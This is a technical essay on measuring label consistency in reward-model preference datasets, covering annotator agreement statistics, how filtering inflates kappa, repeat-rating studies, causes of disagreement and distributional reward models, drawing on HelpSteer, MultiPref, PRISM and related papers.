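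Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) say in *HelpSteer2* that they used weighted Cohen's kappa instead of alpha because few of their roughly 1,000 annotators had labelled the same set of samples. That is a strange reason to avoid alpha, which handles such data well. In practice, using the same statistic for every category matters more than which statistic is used.

### From agreement to an error rate

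If every pair has one right answer and each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p_o = (1 − η)² + η²

Solving for η gives (1 − √κ)/2, where κ = 2p_o − 1. A majority of three labels is wrong when at least two are wrong, which has probability 3η² − 2η³. For 75% agreement, κ is 0.5, so η is 14.6% and the majority is wrong 5.8% of the time.

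| Agreement | Kappa | Error per label | Error of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 5% | 1% |
| 85% | 0.70 | 8% | 2% |
| 75% | 0.50 | 15% | 6% |
| 65% | 0.30 | 23% | 13% |
| 60% | 0.20 | 28% | 19% |
| 55% | 0.10 | 34% | 27% |

A small category gives only a rough estimate of agreement. With 100 pairs and two labels each, the standard error of 75% agreement is 4.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 84%, which corresponds to label error rates between 9% and 21%.

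The formula also assumes all pairs in the category are equally hard. Suppose half the legal pairs are so easy that nobody gets them wrong, and everyone guesses on the other half. Agreement is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%, as before, but the average error per label is now 25%. Taking the majority of three labels doesn't reduce this error, because it all comes from pairs where everyone is guessing. When difficulty varies like this, the average error is higher than the formula gives, so the 15% is better read as a minimum.

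The calculation is meaningful only if each pair has a right answer. If 85% of people really preferred response A in every pair and 15% preferred B, agreement would also be about 75%, with no errors. The formula also misses errors that annotators share, since these don't lower agreement. In categories where the answers can be checked, the error rates in the table are useful for deciding how many labels to collect per pair, but they don't replace checking the answers.

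### Agreement in four categories of HelpSteer3-Preference

Few published studies report label consistency by category. The best figures come from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025), a dataset of 40,476 preference pairs from more than 6,400 annotators. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the STEM category, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency in the language for multilingual prompts.

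| Category | Pairs | Weighted kappa | Standard deviation of preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 0.896 | 2.04 |
| STEM | 4,918 | 0.894 | 2.06 |
| Code | 8,857 | 0.897 | 1.92 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 0.857 | 1.70 |

The multilingual category has the lowest kappa, but its annotators weren't necessarily the least careful. A different company recruited them, and they chose "slightly better" more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that the company may have trained its annotators differently, or that the prompts were easier, so the responses differed less in quality.

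The standard deviations give a rough estimate of how far apart the annotators were. The mean squared distance expected by chance is about twice the variance, so the observed distance is about 2 × 2.04² × (1 − 0.896) = 0.87 for general prompts and 2 × 1.70² × (1 − 0.857) = 0.83 for multilingual ones. This is approximate because the published deviations are for the averaged preference of each pair, not for single labels. Multilingual annotators therefore disagreed about as much as the others. Their kappa is lower because their labels cover a narrower range, which leaves less signal for the same amount of noise. Using pairs of responses that differ more in quality would widen that range, but using better annotators might not.

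The multilingual category also pools 13 languages, ranging from Chinese (30.2% of the pairs) to Indonesian (2.1%, or about 170 pairs). Its kappa is therefore weak evidence of how consistent the labels are in the rarer languages.

Agreement was high in the code category, but a reward model trained only on that category's labels did not reliably recognize correct code. It scored 65.5% on the code section of the reward-model benchmark RM-Bench and 54.8% on the coding section of another benchmark, JudgeBench, where random guessing would score 50%. A model trained only on STEM pairs did better on both, with 68.5% and 66.7%. Wang and colleagues think this is because their guidelines told annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, whereas the benchmarks reward only correctness.

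Despite the multilingual category's lower kappa, the reward model trained on it alone had the best overall RM-Bench score among the conventional reward models, 82.4%. A model trained on the other three categories together scored 79.9%. On JudgeBench, the multilingual model scored lower than the other model, 69.4% compared with 73.7%.

### How filtering raises agreement

All four kappas are for the filtered data. Each pair had three to five annotators. Wang and colleagues first dropped any pair that an annotator had marked as having no valid response. For each remaining pair, they kept the three labels closest to each other, then dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points.

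Keeping only the closest labels raises agreement even if the labels carry no information. Suppose five annotators choose between two responses by tossing coins. At least three of the five labels must match, so keeping the three closest gives 100% agreement and a kappa of 1. The effect is smaller on a six-option scale and absent when there are only three labels to begin with, but this selection never lowers agreement.

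HelpSteer2-Preference shows the size of the effect on real data by reporting kappa at each stage of filtering. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw labels and rose to 0.843 after Wang and colleagues kept the three closest labels and dropped the 10% of tasks with a wide spread. Removing the 22% of remaining pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, such as those with labels −1, −1 and 1, raised it to 0.878. In total, filtering removed about 30% of the tasks before training.

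The comparison between HelpSteer3-Preference and the older HelpSteer2-Preference also seems slightly unfair. The newer dataset's kappas include pairs with an average of zero, but the table comparing the two datasets gives the older one's kappa without those pairs, 0.878. The matching figure would be 0.843.

Some of the gain from cleaning is real. Kappa for HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 while Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines, reviewed the work, removed untrustworthy annotators and kept only the three closest ratings. A final filter on disagreement raised it to 0.791. They discarded about half of all annotations in the process, and the published figures don't separate the effect of clearer guidelines from that of discarding outliers.

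In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied disagreements between individual annotators in HelpSteer2 and in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. They found that most disagreements reflected differences in taste or in how people read the prompt.

| Dataset | Labelling task | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, unfiltered | Direct comparison, ties allowed | 0.268 |
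| HelpSteer2, unfiltered | Difference between two separate ratings | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, unfiltered | Direct comparison, no ties | 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, filtered | As above | 0.843–0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, filtered | Direct comparison, no ties | 0.857–0.897 |

The unfiltered rows aren't strictly comparable, since the tasks, scales and annotators differ. But the gap between filtered and unfiltered kappas is several times the gap between any two categories of HelpSteer3-Preference. A difference of 0.04 between categories could easily arise because the filter removed more of one category than another.

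For that reason, an auditor needs the share of pairs removed in each category, which the main text of HelpSteer3-Preference doesn't give. Suppose the filter removes 5% of general pairs and 35% of legal ones, and both categories end up with a kappa of 0.89. The legal labels were much less consistent before filtering, but the only remaining sign is the category's smaller size. A developer who still has the raw labels can calculate kappa before filtering. Someone with only the public release should ask for the number of pairs per category at each stage.

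Dataset builders sometimes remove categories of prompts before anyone labels them. Wang and colleagues removed non-English prompts and most prompts containing code from HelpSteer2 because their annotators weren't qualified to judge them. The dataset's kappa therefore doesn't measure how consistent labels are in either category.

### Other evidence on where agreement is low

Agreement also depends on which quality annotators judge. In HelpSteer2, kappa for the initial ratings was 0.472 for correctness, 0.465 for helpfulness, 0.342 for verbosity, 0.293 for complexity and 0.169 for coherence. Kappa for coherence is probably low for the same reason that it is near zero in *PairPref*. The average coherence score in the final dataset was 3.64 out of 4, so most ratings were close to the top and chance agreement was high.

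*STATe-of-Thoughts* grouped pairs of arguments by how far apart a language model had scored them. Human agreement was 58.4% for small gaps, 51.5% for medium gaps and 58.3% for large ones. At least for persuasiveness, people did not agree more when the model's scores implied an easier comparison. An auditor who uses a model's difficulty ratings to define categories should check them against human labels first.

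In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had three doctoral students label 300 pairs of Chinese responses, with ties allowed. Agreement between any two students ranged from 76.7% to 80%. The prompts came from a taxonomy of 12 academic disciplines. If the 300 pairs were spread evenly, each discipline would have 25, and the standard error of its agreement would be about 8 percentage points, too large to compare disciplines.

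### Asking the same annotator twice

Low agreement between annotators can come from guessing or from firm but different opinions. Giving the same annotator an item twice helps to tell these apart, because someone who guesses will often give a different label the second time. If annotators agree with themselves 95% of the time and with each other 65% of the time, most of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people. If both figures are 65%, the individual labels are unstable.

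In *Position*, the largest study of label consistency in preference data, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many labels don't record a real preference. They used PRISM, in which people score chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rate how harmful prompts are, both on scales of about 100 points. The more widely used preference datasets were unsuitable because their annotators rarely judge the same output twice.

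The study used text embeddings to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

Neither percentage measures repeat consistency alone. Only 65 of the 136 pairs in PRISM had identical responses. In the other 71, the person had rated two different texts, which may have deserved different scores. A robustness check in the appendix, at the same similarity threshold, finds 43,933 similar pairs and an inconsistency rate of 54.9%. Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain why this is so much higher than 19.9%. The rate in that check stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are loosely related or identical, which suggests that many of its pairs also compare different responses.

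In PluriHarms, the 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts. In four of the pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other, so the ratings should differ. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 inconsistencies are cases where someone rated the worse prompt as more harmful by over 15 points. The three pairs they considered equivalent give a better estimate of inconsistency. The two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of observations on those pairs, and by more than 30 in 17%.

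### The 44 identical repeats

Among the 136 pairs in PRISM were 44 in which the same person had scored exactly the same prompt and response from the same model. The gaps ranged from 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them by hand into four groups:

- 25 were non-attitudes, in which the person seemed to have no preference to report. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.
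- 14 were constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever they notice first. A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54 from the same person, who may have seen it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.
- 4 were measurement artifacts, such as scores of 47 and 1 for a response that merely repeated the prompt.
- 1 was a real but unsettled opinion, with scores of 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political statement.

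The groups correspond closely to the kind of content. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were non-attitudes, as were 7 of the 8 factual cases. Three of the 4 value-laden cases and all 4 requests for a piece of work, such as a story, were constructed preferences. Of the remaining 10 cases, which involved subjective questions, 6 were constructed preferences and 4 were artifacts.

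This breakdown can't show which categories are least reliable, because Ghafouri and colleagues included a repeat only if its scores differed by at least 15 points. There is therefore no count of the greetings or political questions that people scored consistently. Greetings are also more likely than other prompts to recur word for word with the same reply, which alone could explain why they are the largest group. The coders used the type of content to help decide the group, so the match between content and group is partly a result of the coding. The four value-laden cases are too few to support any rate.

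Greetings and simple facts account for 26 of the 44 cases, although the paper is mainly about value judgments. An inconsistent score for a greeting probably does little harm. If two greetings are equally good, random labels train the reward model to score them about equally, which is correct. An unstable label on a political question is more worrying, because it depends on which consideration the annotator happened to think of. Clearer instructions, for example on whether to reward neutrality, might make those labels more stable.

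One objection is that the annotators weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content. This is a fair argument for the harm ratings, but it is less convincing when someone scores the same greeting at 10 and 100, since a bored or confused person might use a slider that way.

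### Sensitivity to wording

The three pairs of equivalent prompts in PluriHarms test whether people respond to the wording of a prompt instead of its meaning. For two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 5% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart. The share was 22% for two questions about finding weaknesses in an app and 24% for two requests for dangerous instructions about a nuclear reactor.

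Ratings were more consistent on the everyday subject than on the technical ones. This difference could come from the topics, but with one pair per topic, it could as easily come from the particular sentences. The average rating for both Goldman Sachs questions was 6.2 out of 100, so most people had no reason to use the rest of the scale.

The reactor requests may not be equivalent either. One asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asks how to maximize power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. People rated the first 15 points higher on average. Random inconsistency would not move the average in one direction, so people may have seen the first as more reckless. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that others might disagree.

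### The flipped majorities

The study reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This result relies on an inconsistency ratio rather than repeated items. The ratio divides the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variance expected for a random set of that person's ratings.

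A high ratio can come from careful reading as well as from unstable judgment. Someone who rates every prompt about weapons at 100 has a ratio of zero for that theme, while a more careful reader who gives 5 to a question about the history of gunpowder and 100 to a request for a bomb recipe has a high ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues find that people with low ratios gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, but this may be because they draw fewer distinctions, so it doesn't show that their stricter ratings are more valid.

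The 18.6% is also hard to trace. In the simulation, random panels of five people voted on each prompt, with a rating of 50 as the threshold for harm. The majority verdict differed from that of panels drawn from the whole pool for 17 prompts when the panels came only from the half with low ratios, and for 11 when they came only from the half with high ratios. The appendix doesn't give the total number of prompts, but 17 would be 18.6% of about 91, and the combined count of 28 would be 18.6% of about 150. In either case, the choice of annotators affected the verdicts on harm, but the experiment doesn't show that filtering annotators makes the verdicts more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

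They also consider the objection that a better statistical model of noise could account for all this. They reply that developers should discard a label that reflects no preference, but reword the question when a label depends on its wording. A developer can't tell which remedy is needed from a single error rate, however well estimated.

In a statistical model, the inconsistency ratio varied more between themes (variance 0.036) than between people (0.008), a less prominent result but a more useful one for auditing by category. Age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted the ratio. If a test with repeated items gave the same result, screening annotators would help less than finding the themes on which most people are inconsistent. But some of the variation between themes must come from how varied their prompts are, so this result is a reason to run that test and not yet a finding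 about reliability.

### Ratings and pairwise choices

Both datasets use ratings, which can be inconsistent even when the underlying preferences are consistent. Someone who scores two responses at 80 and 60 on Monday and at 60 and 40 on Friday has lowered both ratings by 20 points but still prefers the first response. Conversely, a shift of 5 points, well below the threshold of 15, can reverse a close choice.

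The available comparisons suggest that direct choices are somewhat more consistent than ratings. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had five annotators judge the appearance of images in both ways. On the same 612 pairs, Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators, was 0.373 for direct choices and 0.306 for preferences inferred from ratings. At least four of the five agreed on 65.6% of pairs with direct choices and 52.7% with ratings. On HelpSteer2's prompts, the unfiltered kappa was also higher for direct comparisons (0.489) than for differences between ratings (0.389), although the scales differed. Wang and colleagues found that when two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

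An auditor therefore can't use the inconsistency rates from PRISM and PluriHarms as a substitute for the repeat consistency of preference labels. The auditor has to measure that consistency on the dataset being audited.

### Collecting repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the objection about cost with a design that adds 5–10% to the labelling budget. Annotators relabel 5–8% of their items, after labelling at least 20 others and preferably in a different session. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, picked at random within each type of content.

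For preference pairs, the software should swap the order of the two responses in some of the repeats. Otherwise an annotator who always chooses the second response would appear perfectly consistent. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference may have had a slight bias of this kind. They preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, though this could also be because stronger models wrote more of the second responses.

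The design is meant for finding unreliable annotators and needs a change to find unreliable categories, because it samples repeats in proportion to category size. If legal questions make up 4% of the data, they will get about 20 of the 500 repeats. At a repeat consistency of 80%, the standard error would be 9 points, too large to distinguish legal questions from most other categories. It falls to 4 points with 100 repeats and 2 points with 400. The auditor can instead give each category of interest the same number of repeats. Five categories with 100 repeats each would cost the same $250.

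## Telling ambiguous prompts from labelling mistakes

Annotators may disagree in a category because they were careless, or because they read carefully and wanted different things, so low agreement doesn't show that the labels are wrong. Asking the same people twice separates guesses from firm opinions, but a firm opinion can be based on a false belief. An annotator who thinks that Mars has no moons will make the same mistake both times.

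Label errors and ambiguous pairs need different responses, because better annotators will remove the errors but still disagree about the ambiguous pairs. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which discusses disagreement in language data, separates the two by the reason behind a label. Errors come from sloppiness, misread instructions and interface faults, while what it calls human label variation comes from real differences in judgement. Preference datasets rarely record annotators' reasons, so anyone making this distinction usually has to reconstruct them.

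### What annotators disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues tried to separate ambiguous prompts from labelling mistakes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets with low unfiltered kappas. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators chose different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. HelpSteer2's annotators had scored each response separately from 1 to 5, so Zhang and colleagues treated a gap of 1 as a slight preference and a gap of 2 or more as a significant one. By this rule, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverge.

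They read 100 random diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes.

| Cause | What annotators differ over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which of several valid readings to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of writing is nicer | 14% | 22% |
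| Complexity | How much the reader already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to refuse on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to refuse as unable to answer | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | An answer against a refusal | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations and other faults in a response | 14% | 24% |

A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to 161% and 162%. The datasets differ most in the rows about refusals, probably because some of MultiPref's prompts come from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

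The samples are small. To check the list, three of the researchers coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their kappa for choosing exactly the same set of causes was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave credit for partly matching sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. Almost all the percentages are multiples of 2, which suggests they come from these 50 pairs. If so, the 95% confidence interval for errors is about 7% to 26% in MultiPref and 14% to 37% in HelpSteer2.

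Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual taste and differing interpretations influence over 75% of disagreements. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites them for the claim that fewer than 25% are pure annotation error. But the error row in Zhang and colleagues' table counts faults in the responses, not wrong labels. An annotator makes a label error by missing a fault, but not by noticing it and still preferring the response.

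The list also has no category for careless votes. The coders inferred the causes from the responses and the votes, and one response is nearly always longer than the other, so verbosity is an easy explanation. They coded only contested pairs, so the table doesn't show whether length differences are less common where annotators agree. It is good evidence of what people can reasonably disagree about, but weak evidence of how often annotators made mistakes.

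### One right answer or several

An auditor can get a rough idea of what to expect by sorting prompts by whether they have a single correct answer. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin et al., 2024) did this for 150 response pairs, 25 from each of six datasets. Three annotators judged that 44 of the prompts had one correct answer and 106 had several, and estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. A reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 for those with several.

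Some of that gap may come from the choice of pairs, because pairs with several correct answers came more often from the two datasets that the reward model hadn't trained on. On the other four datasets, the correlation was 0.84 for questions with one right answer and 0.69 for questions with several, a difference that could be chance in samples of 40 and 66 pairs. Questions with one right answer also tend to produce more lopsided votes, and a wider range of votes raises a correlation by itself. However, the predictions were also closer to the estimates on questions with one right answer, with an average distance of 0.16 compared with 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1.

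When a prompt has one right answer and two annotators disagree about which response is correct, at least one of them is wrong. Ambiguity is the more natural first guess when the prompt has several right answers. The number of right answers can't settle individual cases, though, because two correct answers can still differ in length or tone, and a poem can contain a factual mistake.

Padmakumar and colleagues also tried to make the reward model less decisive on contested pairs. They had Llama 3 70B judge each training pair ten times and computed a margin m, which is 1 if all ten judgments match and 0 if they split evenly. The loss then becomes

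−log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

so the model has to separate the scores further when the judgments are unanimous. The correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for prompts with several correct answers and stayed at 0.80 for the others. This is a small gain, and it relies on ten samples from one language model behaving like ten people. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this is mixed.

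### How ordinary reward models score contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models give two responses similar scores when people are divided about them. They trained Bradley-Terry models, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on the majority label for each pair. The figures below are the average probability that the models gave to the response they scored higher.

| Held-out pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
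|---|---|---|
| No annotator opposed the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.751 |
| Most annotators called a tie | 0.663 | 0.673 |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.722 |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.731 |

On MultiPref, the model was most confident about the pairs that annotators disagreed on most. Training on every individual label instead of the majority label lowered its confidence for all types of pairs, to 0.669 where annotators agreed and 0.663 where they diverged. A small score gap is therefore a poor sign that a pair is contested. The model may be confident about contested pairs because they often differ in conspicuous ways, such as length, and it has learned which response most annotators prefer.

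Language models acting as judges have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues found that one such judge picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators' preferences diverged and 73% of those where annotators agreed.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) provides the theory behind this failure. It defines "hidden context" as anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's income, the instructions they were following or a random lapse. If u(a, z) is the value of response a in context z, the reward model receives a but not z, so it has to combine the values from different contexts into one score.

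Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users have high incomes. They would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes, and that mentioning the grant is worth 10 points to a low-income student and −1 to a high-income one. The average value of mentioning it is

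0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2

so the chatbot should mention it. But 80% of users choose the response without it, and the reward model learns to score that response higher by log(0.8/0.2) = 1.4. The choices show which response each user prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the average value from such choices, even with unlimited data.

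The ranking does match average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response. This holds for an annotator who is equally careless about everything, but not in the Pell Grant example. In a related result, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove in *MiCRo* that a single Bradley-Terry model can't eliminate all of its error if preferences come from a mixture of subgroups.

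An auditor who treats every minority vote as a mistake would delete the low-income students' labels. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) similarly argues that, for reward models in general, the way developers combine valid but conflicting labels determines which interpretations the model can learn.

### Reward models that predict a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues' proposal was the distributional reward model, which predicts a spread of scores for each response instead of a single score. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and computes

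P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores.

They tested both on HH-RLHF, in which half the labels are for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They measured r², the variance of the predicted means divided by the sum of that variance and the average predicted variance. An r² of 1 would mean the text explains all the variation in scores. The mean-and-variance model had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The lower value on the combined data shows that the model detected the conflict between the two kinds of labels, even though its training data didn't mark which instructions each label followed.

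The predicted spread also helped with safety. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, the version with fixed scores ranked the harmful response higher 32% of the time. When Siththaranjan and colleagues instead ranked responses by the bottom 1% of their predicted spread, this fell to 13%, and accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66%.

However, you can't tell from a wide spread alone what caused it. Siththaranjan and colleagues count irrational and noisy choices as part of hidden context, so annotators' mistakes and their differences in values both widen the spread.

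Zhang and colleagues adapted the mean-and-variance model to learn from individual votes:

1. The model predicts μ and σ for each response.
2. The difference between the two scores then has a normal distribution with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B. The correlation ρ allows for people giving similar scores to similar responses. In training, it depends on the share of annotators who called a tie.
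3. Fixed cut-offs turn the difference into a label. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference.
4. Training brings the predicted share of each label closer to the annotators' actual votes.
5. To find contested pairs, Zhang and colleagues compute |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), with λ tuned on separate data. The lower the result, the more contested the pair should be.

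Suppose two pairs both have a mean difference of 0.2, and ρ is zero. If every σ in the first pair is 0.2, the model predicts that 85% of annotators will call a tie. If every σ in the second is 1.2, it predicts that 23% will call a tie, 22% will significantly prefer A and 16% will significantly prefer B. A reward model that gives each response a single score can't represent this difference.

The classification model is trained on HelpSteer2's ratings to predict the share of annotators who will give a response each score from 1 to 5. Multiplying the predicted shares of 1s and 5s gives a measure of how divisive the response is. The product is 0.09 if 30% give a 1 and 30% give a 5, but only 0.01 if 2% give a 1 and 50% give a 5.

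### How well they find contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the x-ray example. Here it is how often a method ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
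| Mean and variance, original training method | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, trained on vote shares | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Classification | Not applicable | 0.648 |

The new mean-and-variance model, trained on vote shares, predicted annotators' choices with 66.4% accuracy on MultiPref and 68.4% on HelpSteer2, almost the same as Bradley-Terry. The original training method reached only 53.3% and 57.4%.

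With an AUROC of 0.65, the classification model is useful for deciding which pairs to read first, but not for judging individual pairs. Suppose 240 of 1,000 pairs are contested and an auditor reads the 100 that the model ranks highest. If the model's scores are normally distributed with equal variance for contested and uncontested pairs, about 44 of the 100 will be contested, compared with 24 in a random sample of the same size. The auditor will still miss about 196 contested pairs.

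Detection scores are more informative when averaged over a category. If two categories have 400 pairs each, and 60% of pairs are contested in one and 20% in the other, their average scores should differ by about three standard errors. This assumes that the model works equally well in both categories, so the auditor should still collect several votes per pair on a sample from each.

Zhang and colleagues tried the classification model on WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades answers to real user prompts. They ran it on responses from five leading models, averaged the results for each prompt, and read the 50 most divisive prompts. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the grader always favoured complying. Eight of the 50 were underspecified. A model asked for clarification on six of these, and that response lost five times.

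This suggests that the method finds prompts worth reading, but Zhang and colleagues coded only the top 50, so their results don't show how much rarer such cases are in the rest of the benchmark. One of the top three prompts also shows why a contested prompt isn't necessarily ambiguous. It was a request to solve an integral shown in a linked image. One model's reply included an integral supposedly read from the image and received 8 points. Another model's reply, which received 3, was that it couldn't view images and that the user should type the integral out. If the first model couldn't open the link either, its integral was made up, and anyone who preferred its reply made a mistake.

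### Newer distributional models

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that pairwise labels can't determine how large the standard deviations are in the original mean-and-variance model. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged.

This is a serious problem for an audit by category because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. The multiplier could be 1 for recipes and 3 for legal questions without making the predictions any worse. A larger σ on legal questions would then not be evidence that people disagree more about them. Zhang and colleagues' version avoids this because its fixed cut-offs for ties and slight preferences set a scale.

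Fang and colleagues' solution is to add two yes-or-no labels per response, recording whether its quality reaches a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the normal quantiles for the probabilities of reaching each threshold, then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁

With thresholds at −1 and 1, if 84% of people put a response above the low threshold and 16% put it above the high one, the response has a mean of 0 and a σ of about 1. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0 but σ is about 3.9.

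With MultiPref as training data, this raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%, depending on the source of the extra labels. But on another benchmark, PPE-P, accuracy was slightly lower with labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash (58.2%) than with plain Bradley-Terry (59.3%).

The extra labels came from an external reward model or a language-model judge, which gave each response one overall score. These labels therefore don't measure how much people would disagree, and some of the gain may come from that model's knowledge of quality. An audit would need several people to answer the two questions about each response.

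*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead predicts a probability for each of a set of ratings. Unlike a normal distribution, the predicted distribution can have two peaks, as when half the annotators love a response and half hate it. But ratings of a convincing answer with a hidden mistake could also have two peaks, one from annotators who noticed the mistake and one from those who didn't.

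*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes models that keep a single score but learn the cut-offs between "slightly better" and "significantly better" from the data. These models predicted the strength of preference to within one level about 85% of the time. However, they learn one set of cut-offs for the whole dataset, so they don't correct for annotators using "slightly" differently in different categories.

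### The clarification test

All these models predict disagreement without explaining it. To find the cause, an auditor can change one thing about the labelling task and see whether people still disagree. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) supports this approach by matching problems to remedies. It recommends improving the instructions when they lack the information needed to determine a label, and reprocessing or filtering the data when the missing information should have been there. It treats labels that depend on personal values, feelings or beliefs as a separate problem.

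For preference pairs, three changes are worth testing:

| Change | Likely cause if disagreement falls |
|---|---|
| Clarify the prompt | Annotators were answering different questions |
| Allow more time | Annotators were rushing or skimming |
| Supply the relevant facts | Annotators couldn't check the claims |

If none of the three changes raises agreement, the remaining disagreement is probably about taste or values. To test the changes, the auditor can sample 100 contested pairs from a category and have new annotators label each pair in four versions, one unchanged and one for each change. Two labels per pair in each version makes 800 labels. A rise in agreement from 55% in the unchanged version to 75% in another would be about three standard errors.

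The unchanged version is essential because agreement on contested pairs tends to rise when new people label them, even if nothing else changes. Suppose 85% of people prefer response A in some pair. Two annotators will disagree about it roughly a quarter of the time, and the pair will then enter the sample as contested. Two new annotators will agree about it roughly three quarters of the time.

### An underspecified prompt and a factual slip

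One of Zhang and colleagues' examples from HelpSteer2 is the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server." PostgreSQL is a database program. The first response introduces itself as a robust and scalable server, while the second shows a command prompt and waits for input. In an invented example for comparison, a user asks which planets have no moons. The first response correctly names Mercury and Venus. The second is longer and friendlier but adds Mars, which has two moons.

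Suppose the original annotators split evenly on both pairs, and ten new people then label each version. These votes are also invented.

| Version | PostgreSQL, response 1 : response 2 | Moons, response 1 : response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5 : 5 | 5 : 5 |
| More time | 6 : 4 | 8 : 2 |
| Facts supplied | 5 : 5 | 10 : 0 |
| Prompt clarified | 8 : 2 for "introduce yourself in character", 1 : 9 for "reply only with what the server would print" | 6 : 4 for "just name them" |

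People agree more when the PostgreSQL prompt is clarified, but which response they prefer depends on the clarification they see. Both groups of original annotators chose correctly for the way they read the prompt. Labelling either response as the correct one would teach the reward model that one reading is always right.

For the question about moons, everyone moves towards the same response when given the facts. Giving people more time has a similar but smaller effect, because some of them look up the answer. The original votes for response 2 were label errors, and the auditor can correct them.

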